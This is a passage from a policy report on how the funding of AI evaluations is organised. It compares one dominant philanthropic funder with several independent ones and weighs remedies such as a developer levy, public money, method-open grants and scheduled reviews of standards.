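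Suppose five funders each have a 20% chance of supporting an unusual method. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one supports it is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. If all five follow the same adviser, the chance is 20%. If three share an adviser and two decide alone, there are in effect three independent decisions, and the chance is 49%.

How a panel makes decisions can also affect which methods get funded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks each recommender how valuable extra money would be to each applicant. An algorithm then lets the recommenders take turns allocating money according to their own valuations, so one enthusiast can direct some funding to a project the others would reject. A panel that averaged its scores would tend to favour proposals that nobody disliked. Six people who take turns may therefore support a wider range of methods than several foundations that each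 decide by consensus.

### The dispute over concentration

The case for a dominant funder begins with the fact that good tests benefit people who don't pay for them. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express this as a model in which a private producer captures only a fraction, α, of a benchmark's value to society. The producer keeps investing only while

α × social value of the next dollar > 1

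For example, suppose that spending $I million on a benchmark's quality creates social value of $20√I million. A funder that counted the whole benefit would spend $100 million. A company that captured a quarter of it would spend only $6.25 million, a sixteenth as much. A large foundation can come closer to counting the whole benefit, whereas each of ten small ones might hope that another would pay.

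In the model, benchmarks also become more expensive to maintain. A question is most informative when it is close to the limit of what the best AI systems can answer, so as systems improve, the questions must come from rarer and more expensive experts. That favours a funder with specialist staff and a long time horizon. However, Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost rises, and their evidence on experts' pay comes from micro1, a platform for hiring such experts.

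One steady funder can sustain a common method, as the health surveys show. American money supported a common questionnaire for four decades, and when users were asked what they valued about the data, they mentioned comparability between countries. Multiple donors with their own priorities might each have funded a different questionnaire. Open Philanthropy makes a similar case for its support of Epoch AI, saying that companies had little commercial reason to produce public data on AI progress.

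The main argument against concentrated funding is that a dominant funder has blind spots, and Open Philanthropy admits to some. In 2025 it acknowledged that much of the field's philanthropic money came from it and Good Ventures, and that other donors could correct their mistakes. It said it had been slow to recognise that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that the much smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been making its own grants in the meantime. The admission helped make the case in an appeal for more donors, but the error was real and a second funder partly made up for it.

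Conflicts of interest also do more damage when one funder dominates. Excluding METR's predecessor from the 2023 benchmark call because of a family connection was a sensible precaution. In a field with several large funders, it would have been a minor inconvenience, but with one dominant funder, it can cut an organisation off from most of the available money. New funders also bring conflicts. A foundation whose wealth depends on OpenAI would have an obvious one if it paid for tests of OpenAI's models.

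Some advisers to wealthy donors argued in 2026 that two funders the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than one twice as large. They reasoned that an applicant rejected by one could go to the other, and that a scandal at one funder or a fall in its donor's fortune would not endanger every grantee. Grantees would also have less reason to plan their work around one funder's preferences. These advisers stand to benefit, because donors who spread their money need more advice.

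They also acknowledge several objections. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so a second large funder might hire them from the first and inherit its opinions. Two funders might unknowingly pay for the same work. A harmful project would also have more chances to find a supporter. In the five-funder example, independent decisions raise an unusual project's chance of funding from 20% to 67%, whether the project is brilliant or dangerous.

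The two withdrawals support the argument for having a second funder in case the first one leaves. When FTX collapsed, another large funder already knew the field and could take on some of the grantees FTX had supported. No funder of similar size was ready to replace the US government when it left the health surveys, and by May 2026 the programme had had little success in attracting more donors. There is much less evidence that a second funder would widen the choice of methods. That would depend on whether it used different reviewers, and the Future Fund's experience suggests that such reviewers are hard to find without a deliberate search.

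### What each remedy would change

Proposals to reduce dependence on a few funders address different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it would change | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy on developers | Who picks and pays the assessors | Developers' control over access to models |
| Public funding | How much is available for tests that benefit everyone | The range of methods, unless officials widen it |
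| Grants open as to method | Which methods get a chance | Who reviews the proposals, unless the funder changes that too |
| Planned reviews of standards | How long a flawed method goes unexamined | Who pays for the tests |

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose the most detailed version of a levy. Each leading developer would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, roughly $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels, into a common fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose the assessors, and an assessor that worked with a single company would have to move on after a set period. Koivula and Tlaie want to avoid a repeat of the Enron scandal, in which the company's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from it in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud.

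A levy would weaken developers' influence over assessors, but it could create a new form of lock-in. Under the plan, the fund would keep a list of approved evaluation methods and might require assessors to have a track record in red-teaming. The Carnegie Foundation similarly spread its unit by attaching money to a definition. Koivula and Tlaie want the approved methods to evolve, so the risk of lock-in would depend largely on how easily a newcomer could get a method added.

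The plan is also voluntary, and such efforts can be small. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund has raised just over $10 million since late 2023 from four developers and several philanthropies. Two of those philanthropies, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, also support METR. The institute that first managed the fund announced in June 2025 that it was closing, so even pooled money can depend on one organisation.

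Public money could support expensive tests that no company would pay for. Esposito and Zhang recommend publishing the procedures for building a benchmark but keeping its current questions secret, because published questions soon stop working. But as the health surveys showed, a government can cancel a five-year contract about a year after it starts. Support from several governments would be safer. A UN task force is considering long-term arrangements for the surveys and plans to report in March 2027, although there is no agreement yet on who would govern them.

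Of the four remedies, only grants that leave the method open directly target the choice of methods. A funder could ask whether a model would help a novice make a dangerous virus, and let applicants propose a benchmark, a laboratory trial or a study of real users. It would need to compare proposals by how much uncertainty each would reduce per dollar, because a trial will always look slow and expensive beside a benchmark. It would also need reviewers from medicine or economics who have run trials. Delegated budgets like the Future Fund's might work better than an open call. Most of the grants made from those budgets went to opportunities the fund thought it would otherwise have missed, though that was its own assessment after only a few months.

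Planned reviews would help with methods that persist because nobody has the job of replacing them. The health surveys' five-year revisions let every country change its questions at the same time, which kept the results comparable. Five years is much too long for an AI benchmark, but it may be reasonable for a broader question, such as which risks developers should test with human trials. Reviews are easy to postpone when money is short, as the pause in the ninth revision shows, so an AI version would need its own budget from the start, preferably from someone other than the organisations whose methods it examines.
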